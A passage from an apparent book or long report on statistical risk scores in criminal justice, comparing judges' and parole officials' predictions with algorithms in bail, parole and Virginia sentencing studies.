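Two years later, Zhiyuan Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment in *The Limits of Human Predictions of Recidivism* (2020). Under similar conditions, people and algorithms again performed about equally. In three other data sets, the algorithms did better. The gap was especially large when participants were no longer told after each answer whether they had been right. The algorithms also did better when both they and the participants had a richer set of risk factors.

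A parole examiner works under conditions much closer to these later ones. Her files are long, and she usually learns how a prisoner turned out only years later, if at all. Lin and colleagues' findings therefore suggest that a formula would weigh common recorded facts better than she would. The findings don't cover her knowledge of uncommon facts, because the participants never met the defendants and had no private information about them.

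### Equal accuracy and individual errors

Two tools may be equally accurate on average even though one leaves out a fact that matters for some people. In the earlier example of 100 people scored at 40 percent, 20 shared an unrecorded fact that put their risk at 10 percent, while the other 80 were at 47.5 percent. All of these risks are below half, so a tool would predict that none of the 100 will reoffend whether or not it used the fact, and it would be correct for 60 of them. But a board that releases no one scored above 30 percent could release the 20 only if its tool used the fact.

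The AUC would show this difference by rising from 0.5 to about 0.63 within the group. In Dressel and Farid's study, however, the crowd and COMPAS also had similar AUCs, at about 0.7. This does not settle the matter either, because two tools can have the same score on every average and still be wrong about different people. If each tool is wrong about 35 people in 100, they may be wrong about the same 35 or about two separate sets of 35, in which case they disagree about 70.

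*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* examines how much equally good tools disagree in practice. Its data cover about 17,500 releases from Catalan prisons between 2010 and 2019, with the 43 RisCanvi inputs for each. The study used these data to build 78 scoring formulas, which had similar accuracy and similar differences in error rates between groups on the cases they were built from. The formulas weighted the same facts quite differently. The study then applied them to 1,881 people released in 2019.

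Two formulas picked at random gave the same prediction for 91 percent of people, and all 78 agreed for nearly 70 percent. Most of the others scored close to the cutoff, where a small change in any weight can change the prediction. The study concludes that disagreement is limited, and it is far below the theoretical worst case. But for roughly 560 of the 1,881 people, the prediction depended at least partly on which of 78 defensible formulas the prison service happened to choose. An official who departs from the score for someone in this group is not going against strong evidence.

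The study proposes settling such cases in the prisoner's favour by giving everyone the lowest score that any of the 78 formulas produces. On the 2019 releases, this policy wrongly flagged 28 percent of those who stayed out of prison and missed 31 percent of those who returned. Single formulas fitted to the same data, without the search for smaller differences between groups, wrongly flagged 43 percent and missed 17 percent on average. The policy therefore keeps fewer people in prison needlessly but releases more who will return.

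The study found that RisCanvi's predictions could be improved without new inputs. The tool in use missed 84 percent of the people released in 2019 who later returned to prison, and the new formulas missed far fewer. They were trained on a data set 17 times as large, with outcomes assigned by an algorithm that applied the legal definition of reoffending. Part of the difference comes from where each model sets its threshold, since RisCanvi also wrongly flagged only 5 percent of those who stayed out. But balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on people who return and people who do not, rose from about 55 to 71 percent under the lowest-score policy. A prison service should therefore check that it is making proper use of the 43 existing inputs before adding more.

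### Michigan's plan for continuous updating

If rescoring every six months is too slow, an agency can try rescoring continuously. The Michigan Department of Corrections plans to do so from 1 December 2026, in a pilot at selected men's prisons. The new system will estimate each prisoner's risk of future violence and help decide his security level. It will use real-time data, whereas the present system uses information that staff collect on a schedule, according to Mathews (2026), in *New Prisoner Classification System Announced By MDOC*. The department developed the new system with Recidiviz, a non-profit technology organisation that works with criminal justice agencies in 19 states.

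The system does not decide parole. Michigan has four general security levels (I, II, IV and V), which determine how freely a man can move around the prison and how closely staff watch him. According to FOX 2 Detroit's *Michigan prisons using AI to determine inmate potential for violence*, men at Level I have the most freedom and can prepare for release, while Level V has the tightest control and concentrates on violence prevention and therapy. Being wrongly rated Level V makes a man's life harder, but with continuous updating, staff might correct the rating within weeks.

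The department expects the system to predict violence about 30 percent more accurately. Cartwright (2026), in *Michigan Could Use AI To Predict Prisoner Behavior*, points out that the announcement contains no explanation of how this figure was calculated. It also does not list the inputs, and prisoners cannot learn from it whether staff can override the result.

The figure could mean several things. If the old system had an AUC of 0.70, a 30 percent increase would bring it to 0.91, far above what risk tools normally achieve. A 30 percent increase in only the part above 0.50, the score for guessing, would bring it to 0.76, which is believable. The department might instead have counted correct predictions, a poor measure when violence is rare. Until it publishes the measure and the cases it used, the claim is not evidence that continuous updating works. The pilot, which is supposed to test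 performance before any wider use, could settle the question if the department reports results for both systems on the same prisoners.

A tool of this kind is also hard to judge by prisoners' later behaviour. A man at Level V has fewer chances to attack anyone because staff watch him closely. If he stays peaceful, the rating may have been wrong, or the supervision may have worked. His level also affects what he can do to improve his record. Mathews reports that lower levels may offer more vocational training and higher education. If the new system counts courses in a prisoner's favour, men at higher levels will have fewer chances to earn a better rating.

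### Reading the whole file

A language model, an AI system trained on very large amounts of text, could in principle estimate risk from Hale's entire file rather than a fixed list of items. It might even handle his illness better than PATTERN can. General medical writing covers people who depend on oxygen, so the model would not need data on hundreds of past prisoners with lung disease to learn that they tire easily.

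A model that reads the whole file would help with recognising that a fact matters, but it would not establish how much the fact lowers the risk of reoffending. Even if the model explains its forecasts fluently, they still need a calibration check on people released after it made them. The file is also selective, so if nobody wrote down that a prisoner had broken with his gang, a model that reads every page will not find it.

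### What a longer list costs

Dynamic inputs such as attitude take more judgment to record than a count of convictions. An interviewer who rates a man's attitude has to interpret what he says, and her rating then enters the score as though it were as certain as his date of birth. If she mistakes nervousness for hostility, that error becomes part of his score.

Even items that look objective can be scored incorrectly. PATTERN's designers intended the education item to credit people enrolled in a high school equivalency course, but the National Institute of Justice found that the Bureau of Prisons also credits people on the waiting list. An earlier review had found so many discrepancies in how the tool was specified, coded and scored that the government rebuilt it, and the corrected version came into use in 2022. The Salient Factor Score has only six items, which leaves far less room for such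 mistakes.

Adding inputs also does not remove bias in the outcome a tool predicts. On PATTERN's general scales, Black, Hispanic and Asian people reoffended less often than white people with the same score, so the tool overstated their risk by comparison. PATTERN measures reoffending by rearrests, which uneven policing can affect, and adding inputs such as courses completed in prison cannot correct for that. The Bureau of Prisons has been working with the University of California, Berkeley, on a measure based on reconviction, which might reduce the difference.

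Gaming is harder to prevent. The people in the 2019 sample had finished their courses before PATTERN points could have given them much reason to enrol, but the points can now shorten a prisoner's time in prison. Suppose that 25 out of 100 prisoners would take a course without any reward, and that 20 percent of them would reoffend, compared with 60 percent of the other 75. Completing the course is then a strong sign of lower risk. Now suppose the prison offers a reward, and 50 of the 75 enrol as well. If the course itself has no effect, about 47 percent of those who complete it will reoffend. A discount based on the old figures would be much too generous, even though nobody has become more dangerous. The discount would still be deserved if the course lowered risk, which is a good reason to attach points only to programmes shown to work. Refitting the weights on people released since the reward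 began would also help.

Continuous scoring also increases surveillance. A system that updates a prisoner's rating in real time requires a steady supply of records about him, and he may reasonably treat every conversation with staff as part of an assessment. A man who would otherwise admit to a relapse and ask for help then has a reason to keep quiet. His relapse would be missing from the score, and the people who might have treated him wouldn't know about it.

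In Catalonia, a risk score has also had consequences outside its intended use. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* mentions reports of cases in which prison staff lowered a high RisCanvi rating and explained why, but prosecutors then cited the original score to oppose parole. Better inputs would have made a difference to those prisoners only if they had changed the original score.

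Even if these costs were met, there would be too few past cases to cover every combination of inputs. If RisCanvi's 43 inputs were all yes-or-no facts, they could combine in almost nine trillion ways, and the Catalan researchers had 17,500 releases to learn from. A designer cannot look up what happened to earlier people who matched a prisoner on every input, so she has to assume that each fact raises or lowers risk by about the same amount for everyone. That assumption fails for serious illness, because its effect on risk depends on which crimes a man might commit. An item for lung disease would cover Hale but miss the man with the stroke, while a broader item for "serious illness" would group both with people whose illness has no bearing on their risk.

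## Bail: whether judges who overrule a score know something it does not

However many inputs a risk score has, officials will know some facts that it leaves out. Bail offers the cleanest test of whether knowing those facts helps them predict better.

### Why bail is the best place to look

A judge may depart from a score because she disagrees with the forecast, or because she has a goal other than reducing crime. These reasons are hard to tell apart at sentencing, because a sentence is also a punishment. Bail law can leave judges much less room to pursue other goals. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied a large mid-Atlantic city in the United States where the law directs judges to release most defendants. The judges may consider a fact only if it bears on pretrial misconduct, which means a missed court date or a new arrest before the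 case ends. If a judge's decisions lead to more misconduct than following the score would have, with the same number of people released, she has done worse at the one task the law gives her.

Cases also reach the judges almost at random. About 60 judges take turns in a court that sits day and night, so the judge a defendant gets depends largely on when the police bring him in. Among people who arrive at similar times, one judge's defendants will on average resemble another's, even in ways that nobody records. If two judges get different results, it is probably because they decide differently.

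Researchers can also check bail decisions quickly, because they need to follow a defendant only until his case ends, whereas a parole board may wait years to find out whether it was right.

### Selective labels

Researchers can see how a defendant behaves on release only if a judge releases him. They call this the selective labels problem. If a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants with identical records, and eight of the 80 miss court or commit a new crime, a formula built on these outcomes will put everyone with that record at 10 percent. The outcomes can't show whether that figure also fits the 20 she jailed. It is about right if she jailed them for reasons unrelated to risk. But if she jailed them because she knew of threats that the records leave out, and half of them would have missed court or committed a new crime, the true average for the 100 is 18 percent.

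Guessing how jailed defendants would have behaved if released barely narrows the estimate of how many judges do worse than the score. Angelova and colleagues tried the two extremes, assuming that every jailed defendant would have behaved well or that every one would have misbehaved, and found that the share of such judges could be anywhere from 0 to 98 percent.

Differences in leniency between judges let researchers compare a formula with judges using only the outcomes of released defendants. Suppose lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants, strict judges release 80, and both groups see similar defendants. Researchers know how the lenient judges' 90 behaved. They can use a formula to pick the ten riskiest of those to jail, then compare the remaining 80 with the 80 whom the strict judges released. If the formula's 80 behaved better, using the formula was a better way to choose the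 extra defendants to jail than relying on the strict judges.

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues used this method in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), which became the benchmark for later work. They trained a machine-learning model on New York City arrests and simulated what would happen if it chose whom to release. They defined crime mainly as failing to appear in court, the risk that New York law told judges to consider. In the simulation, crime fell by up to 24.7 percent with the same number of people in jail, or the number in jail fell by up to 41.9 percent with no more crime.

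The headline figures depend on a further assumption, because the formula would release some people whom judges had jailed. The researchers assigned these people the outcomes of released defendants with similar recorded facts. That is reasonable only if the judges' private information gave no further sign that the people they jailed were riskier. If it did, the real gains would be smaller. A comparison of lenient and strict judges avoids this assumption, and it also favoured the formula. But a lenient judge had already released everyone whom the formula "released" in that comparison, so it shows more about what a formula can add to a lenient judge's decisions than about what it could do alone.

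The New York judges also did not have this formula to consult. The study therefore shows that a formula can predict better than judges, but not whether judges who see a score know when to overrule it.

### Judges and a score at the same release rate

Angelova and colleagues studied whether judges who overrule a risk score have useful information that the score lacks, using data on 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. For each defendant, the judge received a report with two risk scores, one for missing court and one for a new arrest, and a recommendation to release or detain. The report also contained information not used in the scores, such as a description of the charges, the defendant's address and any warning from a pretrial officer.

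The judges rejected 12 percent of the recommendations to release and 54 percent of the recommendations to detain. The score recommended detention in only about 16 percent of cases, so there were roughly ten harsh overrides and nine lenient ones per 100 defendants. The overrides mostly changed which defendants went free and barely changed how many.

A raw count of misconduct would be unfair to lenient judges, because someone who releases 95 percent of defendants will tend to release riskier people than someone who releases 75 percent, even if both predict equally well. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the score at her own release rate. For a judge who releases 80 percent of defendants, the comparison is with releasing the 80 percent who have the lowest scores:

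effect of discretion = misconduct rate among the people she released − misconduct rate among an equal share of people with the lowest scores.

A judge who ranks people as the score does but prefers a different cut-off gets zero. A positive number means the judge ranked people worse than the score did.

The second rate in the formula cannot be observed directly, because judges jailed some people with low scores. To estimate it, the researchers plotted each judge's release rate among people below a given score against the misconduct rate of those she released. They fitted a line through these points and extended it to a release rate of 100 percent, where no outcomes would be missing. At the lower scores this required little extrapolation, because at least one judge had usually released everyone.

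| | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Average increase in the misconduct rate from judges' discretion | 2.4 percentage points | 0.5 |
| Judges who did worse than the score | 90% | 6.1 |
| Judges who did worse than releasing people at random | 69% | 14.1 |

(The standard error measures how far an estimate is likely to be off by chance. The true figure usually lies within two standard errors.)

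An increase of 2.4 points is about 15 percent of the average misconduct rate. The researchers estimate that following the score without changing the judges' release rates would prevent about 300 offences a year. The other 10 percent of judges did better than the score. The version Angelova and colleagues published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025 reports the same figures of 90 and 10 percent. These are shares of judges, not of overrides, and a judge who did worse than the score overall will still have been right in many cases where she overrode it.

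The comparison with random release is the least certain of these results. The researchers estimate that 14.7 percent of all defendants would misbehave if everyone were released, while 15.9 percent of those whom judges released did so. Taken at face value, by these figures the people in jail were less likely to misbehave than the people released. Of every 100 defendants, judges released 83, and about 13 of those misbehaved, which leaves fewer than two of the 17 in jail who would have. But the 14.7 percent estimate has a standard error of one percentage point. If the true figure were 16.5 percent, more than three of the 17 would have misbehaved, and the judges would have been jailing people of slightly above-average risk.

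Angelova and colleagues note that releasing everyone would lower the misconduct rate among those released. It would still raise the number of people who misbehave from about 13 to 15 per 100 defendants, with 17 fewer people in jail.

The finding that most judges did worse than the score is more robust. At least 87 percent of judges still did worse when the researchers extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the best or worst about everyone else. Ninety-five percent did worse than a more sophisticated machine-learning formula.

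Even when the researchers weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91 percent of judges did worse than the score. This weakens the defense that judges misjudge who will miss a court date but do well at preventing violence, which they care about most. The judges who predicted better also tended to produce smaller racial gaps among defendants of equal risk, which is evidence against the idea that some judges give up accuracy to treat racial groups more equally.

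Luck does not explain the differences between judges either. The researchers split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half and, after allowing for chance, found a correlation of 0.64 between judges' performance in the two halves.

### What the better judges did differently

The researchers divided the judges into two groups to find out why some did better. They called a judge "low-skill" if there was at least a 90 percent probability that she did worse than the score, and "high-skill" otherwise. This standard is generous, since a judge with an 80 percent probability of doing worse still counts as high-skill.

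High-skill judges overrode the score about as often as the other judges, but their overrides were better. The usual complaint about human discretion, that people see too many exceptions, therefore doesn't explain the difference between the two groups. Only a background in law enforcement predicted which group a judge belonged to, with former police officers about 25 percentage points less likely to be high-skill. Experience, sex, race, political affiliation and a law degree did not predict it.

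The evidence that private information made the difference comes from ruling out the recorded facts as the explanation. Both groups treated those facts in much the same way. For example, both were 13 to 15 points less likely to release someone on probation or parole than someone else with the same score. The researchers then built a formula that imitated each group's decisions from the recorded facts alone, removing the judges' private information and their inconsistency. The two imitations produced almost identical misconduct rates, both slightly worse than the score's. The real high-skill judges did better than their imitation, while the real low-skill judges did worse than theirs. The difference between the groups therefore came from something outside the recorded facts.

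Low-skill judges had misconduct rates 3.5 points above the score's, and their use of recorded facts explained only 0.7 points of that gap. Adding facts from the rest of the report, such as homelessness or a warning about threats, raised the explained part to 1.0 point. Inconsistency could account for most of the rest, but it cannot explain why high-skill judges beat the score by 1.5 points, because inconsistency does not improve predictions. The high-skill judges may have noticed details in the reports that the researchers did not code. Some of their lead may also be luck, since the researchers chose the group by its results.

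The better judges may also have prevented misconduct through the conditions they set. For defendants with the same score, they were 12.8 percentage points more likely than low-skill judges to order supervision, 9.3 points more likely to impose drug or alcohol conditions and 7.2 points more likely to forbid contact with someone. If treatment keeps a man with a drug problem out of trouble, the judge who ordered it gets a lower misconduct rate without having predicted anything better. Angelova and colleagues reasonably treat the choice of conditions as a use of private information, since a judge has to know about an addiction to order treatment for it. But knowing what would help a defendant is a different skill from knowing how risky he is.

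The evidence on what misled judges is more specific. Low-skill judges were less willing than high-skill judges to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact did much to predict misconduct. They were more willing to release people with an aggravating factor in the report or a charge of violence against an adult, even though those facts predicted misconduct. They also set cash bail about 10 percentage points more often, and did particularly badly when they used it. The report doesn't cover a defendant's finances, so a judge who sets an amount is guessing whether he can pay it. A wrong guess can keep a harmless defendant in jail because he has no savings, or release a risky one who does.

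Events in other cases could also mislead judges. After a judge heard the case of a defendant arrested for a killing or another serious violent felony while on pretrial release, the judge's release rate fell by 5.4 percentage points over the next four shifts. Usually a different judge had released that defendant, and the case was almost no evidence about the defendants who came next. The release rate fell mostly for defendants whom the score rated low risk, and it fell by 10 points for non-white defendants but less than one point for white defendants. Misconduct among those released did not detectably fall. High-skill judges showed no clear reaction.

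Twenty-eight of the judges also answered a survey about how they decide whether to set cash bail. Low-skill judges gave more weight to race, while high-skill judges gave more to mental health, drug use and what the defendant could afford. With so few respondents, these differences are only suggestive, but they fit the pattern in the court records. The useful facts were about the defendant's present circumstances, and at least some of them could be added to a score.

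### The randomised trial in Dane County

Angelova and colleagues had to rely on statistical methods because every judge in their city saw the score. In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers ran an experiment at first hearings, where a judge either releases the defendant on a signed promise or sets cash bail. For a random half of cases, they gave the judge the result of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), the nine-factor bail tool, and a recommendation based on it. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed 1,891 cases from the experiment in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*

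| Judge's decision and PSA's recommendation | Judge did not see the PSA (943 cases) | Judge saw the PSA (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Both release | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Judge releases, PSA recommends cash bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Judge sets cash bail, PSA recommends release | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| Both cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |

Judges agreed with the PSA 70 percent of the time when they had not seen it and a little over 75 percent of the time when they had. The PSA was harsher, recommending cash bail in about 36 percent of cases, while the judges set it in about 25 percent whether or not they saw the recommendation.

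Random assignment deals with selective labels neatly when the aim is to compare judges who saw the score with judges who did not. Call a defendant harmless if he would stay out of trouble on release. Then

harmless people given bail = all harmless people − harmless people released.

Nobody knows how many people in either half were harmless, but cases were assigned at random, so the two numbers should be about equal and cancel out when we compare the halves. Suppose that in 1,000 cases without the score, judges release 560 harmless people and 140 who offend. In 1,000 cases with it, they release 570 and 130. The score then leads to ten fewer harmful releases and ten fewer needless bail orders, or 20 fewer mistakes, even though the total number of needless bail orders is unknown.

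In the actual trial, seeing the PSA made no detectable difference to the judges' error rate. But with fewer than 1,000 cases in each half, an improvement of two or three percentage points would have been hard to distinguish from chance. The judges also changed few of their decisions after seeing the score, so the error rate could not have changed much. Recommendations had more influence in Kentucky, where Albright (2025) found that lenient ones increased lenient bail decisions by 30 to 40 percent in marginal cases.

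Ben-Michael and colleagues also examined how the PSA would have done without a judge. The PSA never decided a case alone in the trial, and when it recommended release but the judge set bail, nobody could observe what the defendant would have done if released. The researchers could still calculate a range for the PSA's error rate. For both missed court dates and new violent crime, the PSA alone would have made significantly more errors than the judges. It would have set bail for too many people who would have behaved well. Replacing the judges with a large language model also gave worse results.

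### Why the two studies disagree

Most judges in the mid-Atlantic city did worse than the score, while judges in Dane County did better. The results differ partly because the studies used different measures of good performance.

Ben-Michael and colleagues used the PSA's own cut-off and counted a needless bail order and a harmful release as one error each. On that count, a harsh tool does badly even if it ranks people well, because most defendants would behave if released. Suppose a judge and a tool rank 1,000 people identically, but the tool sets bail for 100 more of them, each with a 25 percent risk. The tool avoids 25 harmful releases and adds 75 needless bail orders, so it makes 50 more errors than the judge. The judge does better because she is more lenient, even though she has no private information. Under this way of counting, leniency is correct for anyone whose risk is below 50 percent.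 Angelova and colleagues removed this effect by holding the release rate fixed.

Leniency cannot explain every disagreement between the judges and the PSA in Dane County. If the judges had followed the PSA's ranking with a higher cut-off, they would never have set bail for someone the PSA would release. But they did so in 9.4 percent of the cases where they had not seen the PSA. In that 9.4 percent, they relied on something else or weighed the same facts differently. Because of selective labels, we cannot tell whether they were right to do so.

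The scores also differed. The mid-Atlantic city had developed its own tool from local cases and updated it several times. The PSA assigns points the same way everywhere, although each place that adopts it sets its own rule for turning them into a recommendation. A judge is more likely to improve on a score that fits her county badly.

The two results can both be true. The first is evidence that most judges rank defendants by risk less accurately than a locally fitted score does. The second is evidence that using a score with a harsh cut-off can lead to worse decisions than those of judges who rank defendants no better than the score does. An agency that wants to know whether its officials have useful private information needs the first kind of comparison.

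### Utah, where researchers had the judge's file

Neither study could establish everything a judge knew. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a trial in four Utah counties where the researchers had the same information as the judge. In Utah, a judge makes the first bail decision from a file, without a hearing. The file contains the charges, any criminal history the judge looks up and a sworn statement from the arresting officer, usually a paragraph or two long. For a randomly selected half of defendants, the file also included a PSA result.

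The officer's statement is private information, but here the researchers could read it too. They used a language model to turn each statement into numbers and included those with the recorded facts. They could then compare people with similar files who got different decisions, assuming that nothing outside the file affected both the decision and the outcome. This assumption is more believable in Utah than in places where judges meet defendants, though a Utah judge might still remember a defendant from an earlier case.

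In these 9,855 cases, judges' decisions were much harsher than the PSA's recommendations, the reverse of the Dane County pattern. In 52.7 percent of all cases without a PSA result in the file, judges set cash bail when the recommendation would have been release. That share fell to 46.1 percent when the file included the PSA result. In each group, judges released defendants against the PSA's actual or would-be recommendation in only about 5 percent of cases.

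The rearrest rates give a hint that the judges' decisions contained some information of their own. These are for defendants whose judge did not see the PSA, followed for two years:

| | PSA would recommend release | PSA would not |
|---|---|---|
| Judge released | 9.8% | 17.4% |
| Judge set cash bail | 14.0% | 23.1% |

Even among people for whom the PSA would have recommended release, those given bail were rearrested more often than those released without it. The judges may have seen signs of risk in the officer's statement. But they may also have drawn finer distinctions from the criminal record than a yes-or-no recommendation can express, in which case the full PSA score might show the same difference. Bail itself could also affect rearrest rates, because someone who cannot pay it has less time outside jail in which to commit a crime, but may lose a job while waiting. Imai and colleagues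 caution that raw rates like these cannot show how often the judges were right.

The main analysis assigns a loss to every outcome and adds up the losses under each way of deciding, instead of marking individual overrides as right or wrong. In its simplest form, a new crime after release counts as a loss of 1 and a bail order counts as some fraction of that. Bail is then worthwhile for anyone whose risk is higher than the fraction. A defendant with a 15 percent risk should get bail if a bail order counts a tenth as much as a crime, but should go free if it counts half as much.

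The PSA made the judges more lenient, so it tends to look more helpful to people who think cash bail does a lot of harm than to people who think it does little.

The Utah study also points to the effect of bail on a defendant's behavior, which an ordinary risk score cannot estimate. Imai and colleagues divide defendants into four types: those who would stay out of trouble with or without bail, those who would be rearrested with or without it, those whom bail would keep from crime, and those whom bail would push into it. A risk score estimates only what happens if the judge releases someone, so a man who would be rearrested either way gets the same score as a man whom bail would stop, although bail makes sense only for the second. A judge who knows that a defendant will lose his job if he spends a week in jail knows something about the effect of her decision that even an accurate forecast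 leaves out.

### What carries over to parole

A bail judge has little chance to learn about a defendant. In the mid-Atlantic city, most hearings lasted less than five minutes and took place over a video link, and the judges had usually decided beforehand from the report. A parole examiner has far more to go on, and often has the prisoner in front of her. Martin Hale's file, for example, would include his oxygen supply and his four years off heroin. The finding that 90 percent of judges did worse than a score may therefore understate how well parole examiners would do.

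If some bail judges misread a missing telephone number on a short report, an examiner with a thick file also has many more such details to misread. Pennsylvania's parole interviewers talked to every prisoner, and their ratings still barely predicted who would fail on parole.

The differences between judges probably matter more for parole than the average does. A ban on overrides in the mid-Atlantic city would have improved most judges' decisions but made the best judges' decisions worse. A parole board would want to know which kind of member it has, but that is hard to find out. The bail judges had about 600 cases each, and the researchers still could not reliably rate most of them individually. Louisiana's board held 714 hearings in two years, and its members vote in panels, so even a member's excellent judgment would be hard to detect in the results.

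Parole also lacks most of what makes bail a clean test. A board may refuse release because the crime was grave, in which case it has made no forecast to check. Selective labels are also a bigger obstacle. The bail researchers could estimate what would happen if everyone went free because judges already released 83 percent of defendants, and some released nearly all of those with low scores. Louisiana's board recently granted parole in only 26 percent of hearings, so the same estimate would mean guessing about most of the people who came before it.

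## Sentencing and parole: what officials did with the scores

Sentencing judges have more room than bail judges to accept a score's forecast but reject the decision it points to. Virginia has given its sentencing judges risk scores since the early 2000s, and their decisions show how much an official's other goals can matter.

### Virginia's score for nonviolent offenders

In 1994 Virginia abolished parole, required people to serve at least 85 percent of their sentences and lengthened sentences for violent crime. To free some prison beds, the state also set out to keep 25 percent of nonviolent offenders out of jail and prison. Its new sentencing commission designed a risk score to identify these offenders, and courts began using it statewide in July 2002. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) studied what happened next. Their 2019 working paper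 of the same name describes the tool and most of the results in detail.

The commission built the score from the records of 1,500 nonviolent offenders to predict a new felony conviction within three years of release. Its inputs were the type of offence, any additional offences, sex, age, employment, marital status, recent arrests or confinement, earlier felony convictions and earlier terms in adult custody. Being under 30 added 13 points, more than the nine added for five or more earlier terms in custody.

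Courts used the score for people convicted of drug offences, theft or fraud who had no violent convictions and whose sentencing guidelines called for jail or prison. If someone scored below the cutoff, a ticked box on the cover sheet recommended alternative punishment. This usually meant probation, or a shorter jail term for someone whose guidelines called for prison. A judge could find the score itself further into the worksheets, but they contained no estimate of how likely the person was to reoffend.

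The rules made it easier for judges to overrule the score by jailing a defendant than by granting probation. Judges who gave probation to someone above the cutoff had to explain why in writing, because they were departing from the guidelines. They did not have to explain jailing a low-risk defendant if the sentence fell within the ordinary guidelines, since that still counted as compliance.

The score was also a weak predictor. In the *Online Appendix* to the published article, Stevenson and Doleac (2023) report an AUC of 0.579, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Their own machine-learning model, with many more inputs, reached only 0.591. They suspect that both figures are low because the tool covered only minor nonviolent offenders, who are more alike than the groups most tools are tested on.

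### What the judges did

Judges followed the recommendation in 44 percent of the cases that had one. They also gave alternative punishment to 16 percent of the people who had no such recommendation. ("Judges" is partly shorthand, because most felony cases end in guilty pleas and prosecutors see the score while they negotiate.)

The recommendation still had some influence. Stevenson and Doleac compared people just below the cutoff with people just above it. The two groups should be nearly identical apart from the recommendation, so a sudden difference in their sentences is probably due to it. People just above the cutoff were 6 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23 percent longer. Age, race, criminal record and the other traits the researchers checked did not change abruptly at the cutoff, which suggests that the people filling in the worksheets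 did not bias the comparison by adjusting points to get defendants under it.

To estimate the overall effect, they compared eligible and ineligible defendants before and after July 2002. The tool could only recommend leniency, yet the share of eligible defendants who went to jail or prison did not fall. Sentences became about 7 percent shorter for the fifth of defendants with the lowest predicted scores and about 10 percent longer for the fifth with the highest, apparently because judges treated the lack of a recommendation as a warning.

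The reverse happened with a separate tool for sex offences, which Virginia introduced in 2001. A high score raises the top of the guideline range by 50, 100 or 300 percent, and no score lowers it. But people convicted of rape afterwards became 5 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences fell by about 24 percent. Several judges told the researchers that they feared a public backlash if someone they had treated leniently reoffended. A low score gave them a second opinion to cite. This explanation is plausible because the tool gives no percentage risk of reoffending, so judges could not have learned from it that sex offenders were less dangerous than they had thought. If it is right, a score can change decisions by reducing the blame judges expect to face, even when it adds little information.

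Reoffending did not fall after the risk tool for nonviolent offenses was introduced. In the working paper, the rate of new felony convictions within three years rose by about one percentage point. In the later appendix, the rise is 0.8 points with a standard error of about 0.5, so it could easily be due to chance.

This does not show that judges wasted the score, as is often thought, because the changes in sentences were too small to tell either way. The average sentence was about 11 months, so 10 percent more is roughly one extra month. Suppose that, of 1,000 defendants, 24 percent of the riskiest 200 and 10 percent of the safest 200 would be reconvicted within three years. Holding the first group for another month and the second for slightly less than before would prevent about one reconviction. The study could not have detected an improvement that small, because its margin of error was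 several times larger.

### Who got leniency

Judges' departures followed a pattern. The appendix compares people with the same risk score and the same recommended sentence, allowing for which judge they had and for the researchers' own estimate of their risk:

| Defendant | Difference in sentence length |
|---|---|
| Under 23 | 23% shorter |
| Female | 12% shorter |
| Married | 8% shorter |
| Unemployed | 7% shorter |
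| Black | 13% longer |

The score counts both youth and unemployment against a defendant, so judges were in effect taking some of those points back.

The researchers also tested whether judges were correcting the score's forecasts. If a judge departs because she sees a risk the tool has missed, a better risk estimate should help predict her departures, but the researchers' own estimate did not. They built that estimate from recorded facts, though, so the test shows only that judges weren't reweighing those facts more accurately. It provides little evidence about whether judges were using facts known only to the court, such as that a defendant had entered drug treatment the week before.

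Some departures may have occurred because a judge agreed that a defendant didn't belong in jail but had nowhere else to send him. Stevenson and Doleac cite research by Brandon Garrett and colleagues suggesting that Virginia judges are more likely to divert low-risk defendants if the county has an alternative, such as mental health treatment.

Nobody observed what would have happened if judges had always obeyed the score, so Stevenson and Doleac simulated it, using several definitions of obedience. The simulated figures below are the range across those versions:

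| Effect of the tool on the chance of jail or prison | Measured | Simulated full compliance |
|---|---|---|
| All eligible defendants | No clear change | From 19 points lower to 5 points higher |
| Under-23s relative to older defendants | 4 points higher | 8 to 16 points higher |
| Black defendants relative to white defendants | No clear change | From 2 points lower to 4 points higher |

The fall of 19 points comes from a version in which nobody below the cutoff goes to jail or prison. The rise of 5 points comes from a version that gives a year in jail to low-risk people for whom the guidelines called for prison. It also gives everyone above the cutoff the average sentence for people like them, so almost no one above the cutoff avoids custody. The published article concludes that strict compliance would have meant less incarceration overall but harsher treatment of the young. The young are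 treated more harshly in every version, but whether overall incarceration falls depends on how compliance is defined.

The statewide figures on race also average over differences between judges. Among the half of judges who seemed to respond most to the score, the chance of jail or prison rose by about 4 percentage points for Black defendants relative to white ones after the tool arrived, and their relative sentence length rose by about 17 percent. This was partly because Black defendants had higher scores. Prior imprisonment, employment, sex and marital status contributed most to that gap, and the last three are not criminal conduct. The rest of the increase arose because judges were more willing to be lenient with high-scoring defendants who were white. Stevenson and Doleac are reluctant to generalise from this group, since judges who respond to a score may differ from other judges in other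 ways.

The score's influence faded quickly. The jump in sentences at the cutoff was largest in the first two years, and in most later periods it was too small to distinguish from zero. The share of low-risk defendants who got alternative punishment gradually fell from 45–50 percent to 35–40 percent by 2017. The effects of novelty and training may have worn off, or judges may have tried the score and found it unhelpful. In a survey by John Monahan and colleagues, only half of Virginia's judges said they always or almost always considered the score. One told researchers, "I also don't go to psychics." That skepticism had some basis, since the score's AUC was 0.579 and chance would give 0.5.

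### Was leniency to the young a mistake?

Stevenson and Doleac think that judges who gave a 20-year-old a shorter sentence than a 40-year-old with the same score were mostly acting on their values, though this would look like an error if reducing crime were the only goal. Courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency because young people are more impulsive and less to blame, and every state has a separate justice system for children. Judges were also 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to divert people under 23 on both sides of the cutoff, which looks more like a general policy than doubts about particular scores.

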